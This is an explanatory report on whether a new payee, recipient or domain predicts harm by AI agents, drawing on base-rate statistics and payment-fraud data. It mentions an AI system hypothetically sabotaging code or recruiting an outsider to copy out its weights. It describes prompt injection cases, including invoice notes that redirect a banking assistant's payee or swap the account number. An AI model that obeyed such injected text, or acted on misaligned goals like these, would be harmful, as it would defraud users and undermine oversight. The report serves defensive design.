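# Do new payees, recipients and domains predict harmful actions by AI agents?

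## What the signal is and how a warning signal is judged

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment or an email, without a person performing each step. Suppose a company has an agent pay forty invoices. Thirty-nine list bank accounts that the company has paid before, and one lists an account that isn't in its records. That account may belong to a new cleaning firm, an old supplier that has changed banks, or a thief. The agent could pay, refuse, or stop and ask someone, and the new account may be the only unusual thing about the payment.

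The question is how far that newness predicts harm. The same question arises when an agent emails an address it has never written to, or uploads a file to a website it has never used. An action's *counterparty* is the outside person, account, address, domain or machine it reaches. An action is a *first contact* when the history chosen for comparison holds no earlier dealing with the counterparty. Whether an action counts as a first contact can depend on which history is chosen and on which detail, such as a name or an account number, is used to recognise the counterparty.

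Computer security has long treated behavior that is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this anomaly detection. He traces it to a report by James P. Anderson, who proposed catching impostors by looking for activity at odd hours and abnormal volumes of data. A check for new payees, recipients or domains is a narrow form of anomaly detection that treats only first contacts as unusual.

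### Why the target of a harmful action may or may not be new

Researchers often sort agents' harmful actions by origin. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to stop dangerous agent actions before they happen, uses three origins: the environment, the agent and the user. *AgentDoG* (2026) adds a separate class for tools with tampered descriptions, which here counts as another way for an outsider to steer the agent.

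Outside manipulation mostly means *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, except that the AI is deceived instead of a person. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that it works because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two. For example, an agent processing an invoice can treat a sentence in the notes field as an instruction.

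Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested a case very close to the opening one. They took an open-source banking assistant running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and registered an invoice from a vendor named Contoso Ltd. An automated attack tool wrote the invoice's note. A simulated user then asked the assistant to find the bill and help pay it. In one run, the assistant picked Alice, the attacker, as payee and chose a payment method. It then asked the user for confirmation, as its standing instructions required, and the test ended without a reply. None of the twelve runs of this scenario in the main evaluation produced a payment to Alice. But in the run they describe, the attack had already changed the payee, and a hurried user might have confirmed the payment.

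Attackers who want money or data need it sent somewhere, usually to an account or address that the victim has never used. A check on first contacts could flag such a destination. *A2AS* (2025) describes a hidden instruction in a genuine-looking invoice that makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found web text containing a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), in the attacks it sees against ChatGPT, the attacker most often tries to make the assistant pass secret information from a conversation to a malicious third party.

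Other attacks can do harm without involving a new payee, recipient or domain. Of the 46 attack aims that Zhou and colleagues collected, six concern a stock-trading agent, and all six take place within the user's own brokerage account. They include selling without approval and cancelling the orders that limit losses. Other aims include deleting an audit message and unlocking a door. In another scenario, an ordinary member of a company group chat tries to make the agent post a client's secrets in that chat, which the agent already uses. A theft can also leave the payee unchanged. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "correction" in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent sends the right colleague the wrong amount.

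Harm that starts with the agent itself is less closely linked to new counterparties. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it does what it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes often affect the user's own systems. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites agents whose errors deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and deleting a database involves no outsider. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that plans to install a newer graphics driver, which would break software the user had set up earlier. The driver would come from a manufacturer whose drivers the machine already runs. A mistake does reach a stranger when the agent gets an account number wrong or picks the wrong address. For misalignment, the DeepMind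 paper imagines a system that recruits a malicious outsider to help it copy out its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). That outsider would very likely be a new contact, but a misaligned system could quietly sabotage the company's own code without contacting anyone outside.

The user is the remaining source. A malicious user can do harm through new or known recipients. A fraudster may have an agent write to a thousand strangers, while an employee may have it forward the customer list to a private address that he writes to every week. Similarly, a careless user may tell the agent to pay a forged invoice from an unknown firm or approve ten times the right sum to a familiar one. Careless instructions are also hard to distinguish from an agent's misjudgment. *AgentDoG* counts ambiguous instructions among the risks of user input, while Xiong and colleagues attribute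 the resulting failures to the agent.

So how useful the signal is depends on the type of harm. It should be more useful to a company worried about invoice theft than to one worried about an agent deleting its records.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls new payees a red flag may be making any of three different claims: that new counterparties are more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones, that most harmful actions involve a new counterparty, or that most actions involving a new counterparty are harmful. People switch between these claims without noticing.

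Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 outward actions a month, meaning payments, emails, uploads and connections that reach someone outside the company. Ten of these actions are harmful. The counterparty is new in three of the ten harmful actions and in 8% of the harmless ones. New counterparties are therefore more common among harmful actions, at 30% against 8%, but seven of the ten harmful actions still involve a familiar counterparty. Of the roughly 802 first contacts in the month, all but three are harmless.

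A new counterparty can also be present in most of an agent's harmful actions without being a useful warning. A sales agent that writes to prospects all day, for example, might have a new counterparty in 80% of its harmful actions and 80% of its harmless ones. Knowing that a counterparty is new would then not help tell the two apart.

Much of the confusion comes from reasoning from incidents. A collection of attacks, however large, can show only what share of harmful actions involve a new counterparty. It contains no harmless actions for comparison, so it cannot show whether new counterparties are more common in harmful actions than in harmless ones, or what share of flagged actions would be harmful.

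### From a flag to a probability

Now make the signal much stronger. The company, its 10,000 actions and its ten harmful ones stay the same, and so does the 8% for harmless actions, but the counterparty is new in 80% of the harmful actions. A check flags every first contact. With these figures, still invented, the month looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New counterparty (flag) | 8 | 799 | 807 |
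| Known counterparty (no flag) | 2 | 9,191 | 9,193 |
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the check flags, here 8%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the check does not flag, here 20%. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as often the signal appears in harmful actions as in harmless ones, here 80% divided by 8%, or 10. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 8 out of 807, or about 1%.

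A ratio of 10 sounds strong and a precision of 1% sounds useless, yet they describe the same check. The link between them is a form of Bayes' theorem that uses odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The table shows why the rule holds. There are 10 × 0.80 flagged harmful actions and 9,990 × 0.08 flagged harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives (10 / 9,990) × (0.80 / 0.08), which is the odds before the flag times the likelihood ratio. The odds before the flag are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds after the flag are 10 to 999, or roughly 1 to 100. The flag makes harm about ten times as likely, but the probability is still only about 1%.

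The other row of the table shows that when an action is not flagged, the chance that it is harmful falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,600. That is a real improvement, but nearly all actions were harmless to begin with.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 1.2% if the check flagged all ten. For half the flags to be right with the miss rate unchanged, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 8% to 0.08%. Axelsson found that false alarms limit intrusion detection in the same way. He assumed a small computer network with a million log records a day, of which twenty belonged to intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it missed 30% of the intrusive records at that same rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. He also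 believed that if few alarms were real, a security officer would soon learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to examine each one. The invented company should worry about this too, since it would get 807 flags a month, or about 37 every working day. Whether catching eight harmful actions justifies 799 false alarms depends on how much harm is prevented and how disruptive the false alarms are.

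A real medical test has figures very close to the invented ones. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) describes a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72% of cases and wrongly flags 7% of healthy men, a likelihood ratio of 10.3. In 80-year-old men, for whom he assumes an 80% chance of the disease, a positive result is right 97% of the time. In 25-year-olds, with an assumed chance of 0.5%, a positive result from the same test is right less than 5% of the time.

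The same thing happens with monitors for AI agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study a detector for runs in which an agent quietly leaves its task unfinished. In their main results, they set its threshold to allow it to flag 10% of good runs. At that rate, if 1% of runs failed, at most about 9% of its flags would be right, even if it caught every failure. They report that precision stays low when failures are rare, and they advise using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. Google's researchers had a similar problem when they searched a public archive of web pages for prompt injections. Early searches turned up an overwhelming number of false positives, mostly research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

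For the same reason, precision measured on a test set can mislead. The invented check would have a precision of 91% on a benchmark split evenly between attacks and ordinary tasks, but only 1% in the company.

The base rate of one in a thousand is the least certain number in the example. At one in ten thousand, precision falls to about 0.1%, and at one in a hundred it rises to about 9%. The rate also depends on what counts as an action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude judged only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single steps in which an agent uses a tool) to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Dividing harmful payments and emails by all tool calls would therefore give a far lower base rate than dividing them by payments and emails alone.

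A signal's likelihood ratio is fixed in theory but can vary between settings in practice. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which tests gave more false positives where the disease was more common. The variation is probably larger for agents. A bookkeeping agent that pays the same forty suppliers every month and a sales agent that writes to strangers will have very different false alarm rates under the same check. Unlike a disease, an attacker who knows of the check can also adapt by targeting a counterparty the agent already deals with, which lowers both the 80% detection rate and the likelihood ratio.

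## Deciding what counts as a counterparty and when it is new

In the invented company, 8% of harmless actions involved a new counterparty. To calculate this figure, its engineers had to decide which detail identifies a counterparty and which records to search for it. They might have got 2% or 70% from the same logs if they had decided differently.

A designer has to choose the key that identifies a counterparty, whose dealings go into the history, what condition they must meet to be added, and how long they stay there.

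### One invoice, several identity keys

A real fraud shows how much the key used to identify a counterparty matters. FDIC OIG's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme*, from the inspector general of a US bank regulator, describes a gang that got into the emails between a supplier and its customer in October 2020 and learned of unpaid invoices for over a million dollars. One of the gang set up an email account in the name of the supplier's president, on a domain one letter different from the supplier's. He wrote to the customer that the supplier had changed banks and gave the number of a recently opened account. The customer wired the money there.

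Suppose an agent receives a similar invoice. The company has bought from Harlow Paper, a supplier invented for this example, for three years. The email's display name is "Harlow Paper", but the sender's domain is harlowpapers, with an extra s. The email links to a PDF on a file-sharing site that the company uses every day, and the PDF asks for payment into an account that isn't in the company's records. The table compares this forgery with an ordinary Harlow invoice and with one that Harlow sends after changing banks.

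| Identity key | Ordinary invoice | Harlow has changed banks | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | known | known | known |
| Sender's email address | known | known | new |
| Sender's domain | known | known | new |
| Domain of the file-sharing site | known | known | known |
| Exact web address of the PDF | new | new | new |
| Account that shared the PDF | known | known | new |
| Bank account | known | new | new |

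The display name and the file-sharing domain are never flagged here, and the exact web address always is, so none of the three distinguishes the forgery from the rest. The sender's address, the sender's domain and the sharing account all do. But if the thief had taken over Harlow's real mailbox and file-sharing account, those last three would be marked "known". Only the bank account would still be new, so the forgery would look the same as a genuine change of bank.

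A display name is the weakest way to identify a counterparty, since anyone can type one. Even a legally registered name proves little. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a Latvian company under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Two American internet companies that regularly bought from the real manufacturer sent him more than $120 million. British banks now use a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name a payer enters with the name on the account. Nationwide's *Confirmation of Payee explained* lists four results: a match, a close match, no match, or no check possible. Such a check would probably have returned a match for Rimasauskas's accounts. It can also fail for an honest firm, because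 the name on a business's account may differ from its trading name, as the trade body UK Finance points out.

Whether to treat an email address or a whole domain as the counterparty depends on who controls the domain. If Harlow's accounts clerk leaves and her successor writes from a new address at the same domain, a check on addresses raises a false alarm that a check on domains would avoid. On a public email service, though, millions of strangers share the domain, and one earlier message to any of them would make all the others count as familiar. File-sharing sites, code hosts, marketplaces and payment apps have the same problem. For these, the check has to use the account on the platform, which the agent's tool may not report.

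Lookalike domains should be caught by an exact comparison in ordinary code, because a language model asked whether harlowpapers is the usual supplier might well overlook the extra letter. Microsoft's anti-phishing settings for business email also check for resemblance, such as a protected person's display name with a different address, or the domain contoso with accents on two of its letters. Resemblance is a separate signal from newness and probably a stronger one, because few legitimate new counterparties have a domain one letter away from a regular supplier's. It should only add suspicion, since a check that accepted near matches as the known supplier would accept the forgery.

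Matching on exact web addresses makes sense when loading an address can itself cause harm, since a link can carry private data to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that lets an agent load an address automatically only if the address already appears in an independent index of the public web. Exact addresses are far too specific for invoices, because every PDF has its own address and would count as new.

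For payments, the bank account is the best key because it decides where the money goes. A thief can copy everything else on Harlow's invoice, but if he copies the account number too, Harlow gets paid. One American rule, described in Nacha's *Supplementing Fraud Detection Standards for WEB Debits* (2020), requires a business that takes money from a consumer's bank account over the internet to validate the account number at its first use, and again if the consumer changes it. The rule wouldn't have covered the Harlow invoice, because it concerns money coming in and excludes payments between businesses, but it shows that a check on account numbers treats an old customer with a new account as new.

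The right key therefore depends on the action. It is the email address when the agent replies to the email, the web address when it opens the link, and the bank account when it pays the bill. A check can also combine keys. For example, checking the name along with a new account distinguishes a known supplier whose details have changed from a new supplier. A reviewer would want to know which it is, because they would ask a different person in each case.

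### Whose history to search

Suppose a marketing manager asks her agent to pay a caterer. Neither she nor the agent has dealt with the caterer before, but the finance department's agent paid the same account last spring. The caterer is new to the session, the agent and the user, but not to the organisation, and its website has been public for years.

An organisation's history includes each user's, so a counterparty that is new to the organisation is also new to the user. Switching from the user's history to the organisation's can therefore only remove flags, and it may remove correct ones as well as false alarms. In an invented example, a check against each user's own history flags 90% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. With the organisation's history, the same check flags 80% and 8%, a ratio of 10. The ratio rises because the switch removes a larger proportion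 of the false alarms than of the correct flags. It would fall if harmful actions mostly went to people whom another department already knew.

For payments, the organisation's history seems the natural choice, because suppliers deal with the company and not with one employee. For data, using the organisation's history is riskier. If a sales agent sends the customer list to the payroll provider, the recipient is familiar to the organisation, and only a narrower history would reveal that the transfer is odd. Microsoft's Sentinel, a security monitoring product, has separate fields for whether a user is accessing a resource for the first time, whether anyone in the organisation is, and whether the access is uncommon among the user's peers. The peer group is a useful compromise between individual and organisation-wide history where the rate of new connections varies widely, as Metelli's *New edge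 activity and anomaly detection in a large computer network* found for computers.

A session is usually too short to serve as the history, because each one starts empty. Using the agent's own history requires deciding what counts as the same agent. A company may run twenty copies of a bookkeeping agent and replace the underlying model twice a year. If each copy or version had its own history, Harlow would count as new to each one, so it makes more sense to attach the history to the job.

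The public's history shows whether anyone at all has dealt with a counterparty before. An established manufacturer that the company has never bought from is new only to the company, while the domain harlowpapers, registered for the fraud, is new to everyone. The security company Infoblox says in its 2026 threat report that it rated nearly 25% of 120 million newly observed domains as high or critical risk. That is far higher than the 1% precision of the invented check, though a vendor's risk rating is not the same as confirmed harm. The report also found that 88% of threat-related domains appeared in only one customer's network, so other companies will often have no record of a malicious domain. The 88% doesn't show that a domain seen at only one customer is dangerous, because many harmless domains may be just as obscure.

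Anyone can look up a domain in public records and web indexes, but there is no such index for bank accounts or private email addresses. A bank may know that hundreds of its customers have paid an account for years, while an organisation sees only its own payment records. For payments, those records are often the widest history available to it.

### How long familiarity lasts

Whether a counterparty counts as new also depends on how far back the history goes. Microsoft's Sentinel looks back 180 days for a user's first access to a resource, 90 days for a first connection from a country and 30 days for a new browser. With a 180-day window, an insurer that a company pays only once a year would count as new each time. A longer window would prevent those false alarms, but counterparties that have since changed would also still count as familiar.

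Domains can change hands without warning. For *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, Miramirkhani and colleagues registered 201 expired domains, at about $7 each, to record the traffic a new owner would receive. In four months, their servers logged more than 650 million requests from about 5.5 million internet addresses. Many of the requests came from software that was still contacting the old service. The researchers chose domains that had been busy before they expired, so a typical expired domain would attract much less traffic. Encryption does not protect the traffic from the new owner, because the connection leads to that owner's server.

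Infoblox found that nearly 20% of the generic domains (those with endings such as .com rather than country endings) registered in the first half of 2026 had belonged to someone before. *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises Infoblox's findings on one criminal group that has spent nearly $7 million on expired domains. The group put 76% of them into use within a week of registering them and 94% within two weeks.

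At that speed, a rule that treats a counterparty as new after six months without contact would often come too late. It would be better to base the rule on an event. The check should treat a domain as new if its current registration began after the company last dealt with it. This takes one lookup and would not flag an insurer just because the company deals with it only once a year. It would miss a domain sold before it expired, since a sale normally leaves the registration date unchanged, so a long time limit is still worth having as a backup. For a supplier's bank account, the obvious event is a notice of changed details, which the check on account numbers already covers.

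A single past contact is weak evidence that a counterparty is legitimate. Under the Nacha rule, one successful earlier payment exempts an account number from validation. That payment shows that the account exists and works, which is much of what a business collecting money needs to know. A company sending money also needs to know who owns the account, because a payment to a thief's account goes through just as one to Harlow's does. Fraud also takes time to discover. The Rimasauskas scheme ran from about 2013 to 2015, and if the victims paid any of his accounts twice, a check on account numbers would have treated the second payment as familiar.

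Microsoft's email protection has both a strict and a lenient rule for when a sender stops being new. A safety tip appears on messages from first-time senders and from senders the recipient doesn't often hear from, so one earlier message isn't enough to remove it. But with certain settings on, the protection against impersonation stops working once the sender and recipient have exchanged email. A designer who wants a rule in between could require several contacts, or a first contact at least sixty days old with no complaint since. The delay matters more than the number of contacts, because it gives the real supplier time to ask why it hasn't been paid.

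### What makes a counterparty familiar

The *update rule* determines when a new counterparty is added to the history. The simplest rule adds each counterparty as soon as an action reaches it. Suppose an agent falls for the forged invoice and pays the thief's account every month for a year. Under this rule, the check flags only the first payment. If nobody examines that flag properly, the other eleven payments pass because the check treats the agent's first mistaken payment as evidence that the account is safe.

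A stricter rule adds a counterparty only after someone has confirmed it. European payment law takes a similar approach. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the UK version of the rules, a customer can keep a list of trusted payees. Whenever the customer creates or changes the list, the bank must apply strong customer authentication, which means proof of identity from at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. The bank may then skip this authentication for payments to anyone on the list. The European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes the same requirement from EU law for changes to the list.

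Authentication proves that the customer approved the payee, but not that the payee is honest, since a clerk who believes the forged invoice will approve it. Independent confirmation of the Harlow invoice means calling Harlow on a number from the old records, because the number on the invoice may belong to the thief. Likewise, an agent that "verifies" an account by replying to the email that supplied it may be writing to the thief.

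Under a strict rule, a new cleaning firm that bills every week will raise a flag every week until somebody confirms it, and reviewers who see the same harmless name four times may start dismissing it automatically. One way to avoid this is to mark counterparties in the history as "seen" or "confirmed". Small payments could go to counterparties that have only been seen, while large ones wait for confirmation. Blocked attempts should not earn either mark. Incoming messages should not either, because a stranger could then become a familiar recipient by writing first, which is one of several ways to poison a history.

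### New, rare, disreputable, recent or unauthorised

Newness often comes with several other warning signs, so a check meant for one can easily end up testing for another.

Rarity is the property closest to newness. An insurer that a company pays each January is a rare payee but not a new one, provided the payment history goes back far enough. Microsoft's Sentinel has separate fields for "first time" and "uncommon", whereas the email safety tip uses the same wording for both. A measurement of how often that tip accompanies fraud would therefore combine new senders with rare ones.

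Bad reputation is based on evidence about the counterparty's conduct. If criminals hack the website of a supplier that the company has used for ten years, the site may be added to a blocklist even though it is still familiar to the company. A dentist whom an employee's agent contacts for the first time is new but has no bad reputation. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which looks for suspicious sign-ins, likewise has one detection for sign-ins with unfamiliar properties and another for sign-ins from internet addresses with a record of malicious activity.

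Recent registration refers to the age of the domain or account, which is the same for everyone. A manufacturer can be new to the company even if its website dates from 1998. Conversely, a domain the agent has used before may have expired and been registered again last week. Most new registrations aren't known to be malicious. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* counted nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025, of which 10% were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. It estimates that bad actors may have bought 20%, allowing for later listings and for criminal domains that the lists miss.

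An action is authorised if the user or company has allowed it, whether or not the recipient is new. When an office manager tells the agent to hire a plumber and pay him, the payment is authorised even though the plumber is new. But the agent might also send salary records to the printing firm that makes the company's brochures, a familiar recipient, without anyone having authorised it. A history of dealings doesn't show whether an action is authorised, because it records who received something before, not what they were entitled to receive.

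### Starting with an empty history

An agent on its first day has no history, so every counterparty counts as new, a problem called the *cold start*. If the company in the opening example gave its forty invoices to such an agent, the check would flag all of them, and the flags wouldn't distinguish the invoice with the unrecorded account from the rest.

Entra ID Protection deals with cold starts by waiting. Its detection for unfamiliar sign-ins stays off for at least five days for a newly created user while the system learns the user's habits, and a user can return to this learning mode after a long absence. Its detection for implausible travel between sign-ins learns for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Waiting avoids many false alarms, but it leaves the first days without these checks, and the system may learn an intruder's activity in that period as normal.

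Agents often take over a job that somebody did before, which gives the company a better option. It can load its supplier ledger and address book into the agent's history on the first day. Thirty-nine of the forty invoices would then pass and one would raise a flag. The ledger will contain some inactive suppliers and old mistakes, so it needs cleaning first. If nobody did the job before, the company can fall back on the history of similar agents, though deciding which agents are similar takes judgment.

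For some agents, such as sales agents, the cold start never ends, because they keep meeting new counterparties however long their history grows. A designer therefore needs to know how often new counterparties will appear after the initial surge.

### Estimating how many newcomers to expect

A formula from wartime codebreaking gives an estimate. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised it while working on German ciphers, and it needs only two counts from the log:

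chance that the next counterparty is new ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of contacts in the log and N₁ is the number of counterparties that appear in it exactly once. If 60 counterparties appear once in a log of 1,000 contacts, the estimate is 60 / 1,000, or 6%.

The counterparties in a log provide evidence about those outside it, and *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why. If we remove one contact from the log and treat it as the next to arrive, it would have been new if its counterparty doesn't appear among the remaining 999 contacts. This happens when the counterparty appears only once in the full log. Repeating this for all 1,000 contacts gives 60 that would have been new.

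The estimate is fairly accurate when its assumptions hold. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proved that for independent contacts the mean squared error is at worst about 0.608 / n. With 1,000 contacts, the typical error is then the square root of 0.000608, or about 2.5 percentage points. Most logs do better than the worst case. His more detailed formula also uses N₂, the number of counterparties that appear exactly twice:

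mean squared error ≈ [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)] / n

If 25 counterparties appear twice in the example log, the estimate is 6%, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

This lets a designer compare definitions before building anything. The same log might contain 60 domains that appear only once but 700 exact web addresses that appear only once, so a check on web addresses would flag around 70% of actions. Since nearly all actions are harmless, these percentages are also rough forecasts of the false alarm rate. They don't show how many harmful actions the check would catch, because an attacker doesn't choose an account at random from the company's usual contacts.

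The forecast is less reliable over longer periods. At a 6% rate, the next 10,000 actions would produce 600 flags. The true number should be lower if the history records every new counterparty, because fewer unseen ones remain over time. It could be higher if the history records only confirmed counterparties, because unconfirmed ones raise a flag each time they return.

The formula assumes that contacts are drawn independently from one unchanging mix. Emails often aren't independent, because they come in threads. Pananjady and colleagues study a "sticky" sequence that usually stays with the current item and occasionally draws another at random. For example, a sales agent might continue its current conversation 90% of the time and otherwise write to a random person from an enormous pool. In 1,000 emails it would start about 100 conversations, nearly all with strangers, but only about ten would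 end after a single email. The formula would therefore estimate a 1% chance that the next email goes to a stranger, when the real chance is about 10%.

Their remedy is to remove a window of neighbouring contacts along with the one being tested, so that the rest of a conversation can't make its own first message look familiar. A simpler fix for email is to count each conversation once. The sales agent's log then has about 100 conversations with about 100 people who each appear once, and the formula correctly indicates that almost every new conversation will be with a stranger.

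Such repairs don't help when the agent's task changes. If the company tells its bookkeeping agent to collect quotes from new suppliers, the old log covers a job the agent no longer does, and the share of new counterparties could jump from 6% to nearly 100%. The same happens on a smaller scale when the company opens a foreign office or takes over a competitor. The estimate has to start again from contacts made after the change. Until there are enough of them, a burst of flags may mean only that the agent has new work.

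## What payment fraud shows about new payees

Banks were dealing with suspicious new payees long before AI agents came into use. In *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, a criminal deceives the account holder into making a bank transfer. The victim may believe that she is paying a deposit on a car, moving her savings to a "safe account" or helping a man she met online. She makes the payment herself, on her usual phone and with the right password, so the payee may be one of the few unusual things her bank can see.

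UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* counts 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million, of which £75.6 million came from business and other non-personal accounts. The average case cost about £2,300. Fraud in which the account holder never authorised the payment, mostly using stolen card details, cost more in total (£703.4 million) but only about £180 per case.

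The stolen money usually has to go to an account that the victim has never paid. The accounts she has paid before belong to people and businesses such as her landlord, her friends and the shops she uses, but the criminal needs an account he controls. He often gets one from a *money mule*, a person who lets criminals move money through their account. A mule's account may be years old with an ordinary history, so it can be new to the victim but familiar to the bank that runs it. Most APP frauds therefore very likely begin with a first contact, though this is inferred from how the crime works rather than measured.

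### The two shares needed for a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for new payees is the share of fraudulent transfers that go to first-time payees divided by the same share among legitimate transfers. UK Finance's report breaks the fraud down by type of scam, payment system and banking channel, but not by whether the victim had paid the account before, and it has no figures on legitimate transfers to new payees. The first share is plausibly high, but we can't calculate the ratio from these data.

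Better figures for the base rate come from Open Banking, the British body behind the system that lets apps start payments from a customer's bank account. It reports that around one in 2,500 payments across the industry was fraudulent in 2025, compared with around one in 6,000 payments made through its own system.

The missing figure, the share of honest payments that go to new payees, matters a great deal because only one in 2,500 payments is fraudulent. Suppose that every fraudulent payment and 5% of honest payments went to new payees. Both numbers are invented, and the first is generous to the signal. The likelihood ratio would be 20, and about 1 in 126 payments to new payees would be fraudulent. That fraction would be 1 in 26 if only 1% of honest payments went to new payees, and 1 in 501 if 20% did. A bank could quickly calculate its own figure from its payment records. Precision would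 probably be lower for companies, because Open Banking (2026) finds that fraud rates for businesses are well below those for consumers.

### Only the first payment is new

Many victims pay the same criminal repeatedly, so not every fraudulent payment goes to a new payee. UK Finance counted 519,433 fraudulent payments across 248,070 cases in 2025, or 2.1 per case. If the victim in each case paid a single account, and had never paid it before, only the first payment went to a new payee. That would be 48% of all the fraudulent payments.

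The table applies the same assumption to each type of scam. In an advance fee scam, the victim pays a fee to release a fake prize or inheritance, or a deposit on goods that don't exist. In an invoice or mandate scam, the criminal diverts a payment meant for a real supplier or tradesman. In CEO fraud, the criminal poses as the boss and orders an urgent payment.

| Type of scam | Cases | Payments | Payments per case | First payments as share of all |
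|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | 262,876 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Investment | 14,893 | 57,213 | 3.8 | 26% |
| Romance | 6,335 | 61,501 | 9.7 | 10% |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | 83,261 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Invoice and mandate | 2,305 | 3,729 | 1.6 | 62% |
| CEO | 197 | 252 | 1.3 | 78% |
| Impersonating police or bank | 6,016 | 19,196 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Other impersonation | 18,435 | 31,405 | 1.7 | 59% |
| All | 248,070 | 519,433 | 2.1 | 48% |

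The 48% is a rough estimate. The true figure could be higher, because a criminal may have one victim pay several mule accounts that are all new to her, or lower, because some first payments will have gone to accounts the victim already knew. The trend is clearer. The same calculation gives 63% for 2020, so victims now make more payments per case than they did then.

A check that flagged every first payment to a new payee might miss about half of APP fraud payments but hardly any cases, since nearly every case has a first payment. The share of cases is the right measure if someone acts on the first flag and stops the scam. Otherwise the share of payments is, because the later payments raise no flag.

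UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments, which may not look unusual, and that romance scammers usually ask for little at first. The average investment scam case involves about four payments and £14,900 in total. For example, a hypothetical victim might send one payee £300, then £1,500, £4,000 and £9,100. Only the first payment, 2% of the money, would go to a new payee.

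The bank may also get little warning of investment and romance scams, because victims can take years to realise they have been defrauded. A rule that treats a payee as familiar after sixty days without a complaint relies on a real supplier asking for its money. In an investment scam, no supplier is waiting to be paid, so the rule could treat the criminal's account as familiar long before the victim has any doubts.

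In one UK Finance case study, a bank intervened when a roofing company demanded a second payment from two customers. They had already paid the company £16,000 by card for work on their gutters. In April 2025 they went to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them on suspicion of fraud. A check for first contacts would not have flagged the roofers, because the customers had already dealt with them. The employee could consider the size of the second demand, how soon it followed the first and the customers' vulnerability.

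### Fraud against trusted payees

If new payees are a warning sign, payments to familiar ones should be safer. European banks may skip strong authentication for payees on a customer's trusted list, and data on these lists allow a partial test.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives fraud rates for payments made without authentication, grouped by the reason for skipping it. Each rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that kind. For ordinary bank transfers to payees whom customers had expressly marked as trusted, the rate was between 0.003% and 0.004% in every half-year from 2022 to 2024. That is three or four times the rate for all bank transfers, which was about 0.001%.

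For other kinds of payment the comparison comes out differently:

| Payments in 2024 | Fraud rate, trusted payees | Fraud rate, all payments of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| Remote card payments | 0.02–0.03% | 0.091% |
| E-money (balances held in payment accounts) | 0.023% | 0.018% |

The bank transfer figure is good evidence that a trusted label does not make a payment safe. It is much weaker evidence that familiar payees are riskier than new ones, because payments to the two groups differ in many other ways.

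The average fraud rate for all bank transfers includes payments that companies send through secure corporate systems, where the rate is only around 0.0001%. These payments lower the average, but they have nothing to do with whether a consumer has paid someone before. A fair comparison would be between payments to new payees and payments to previously paid ones, made by similar customers sending similar amounts. The EBA and ECB report doesn't include this breakdown.

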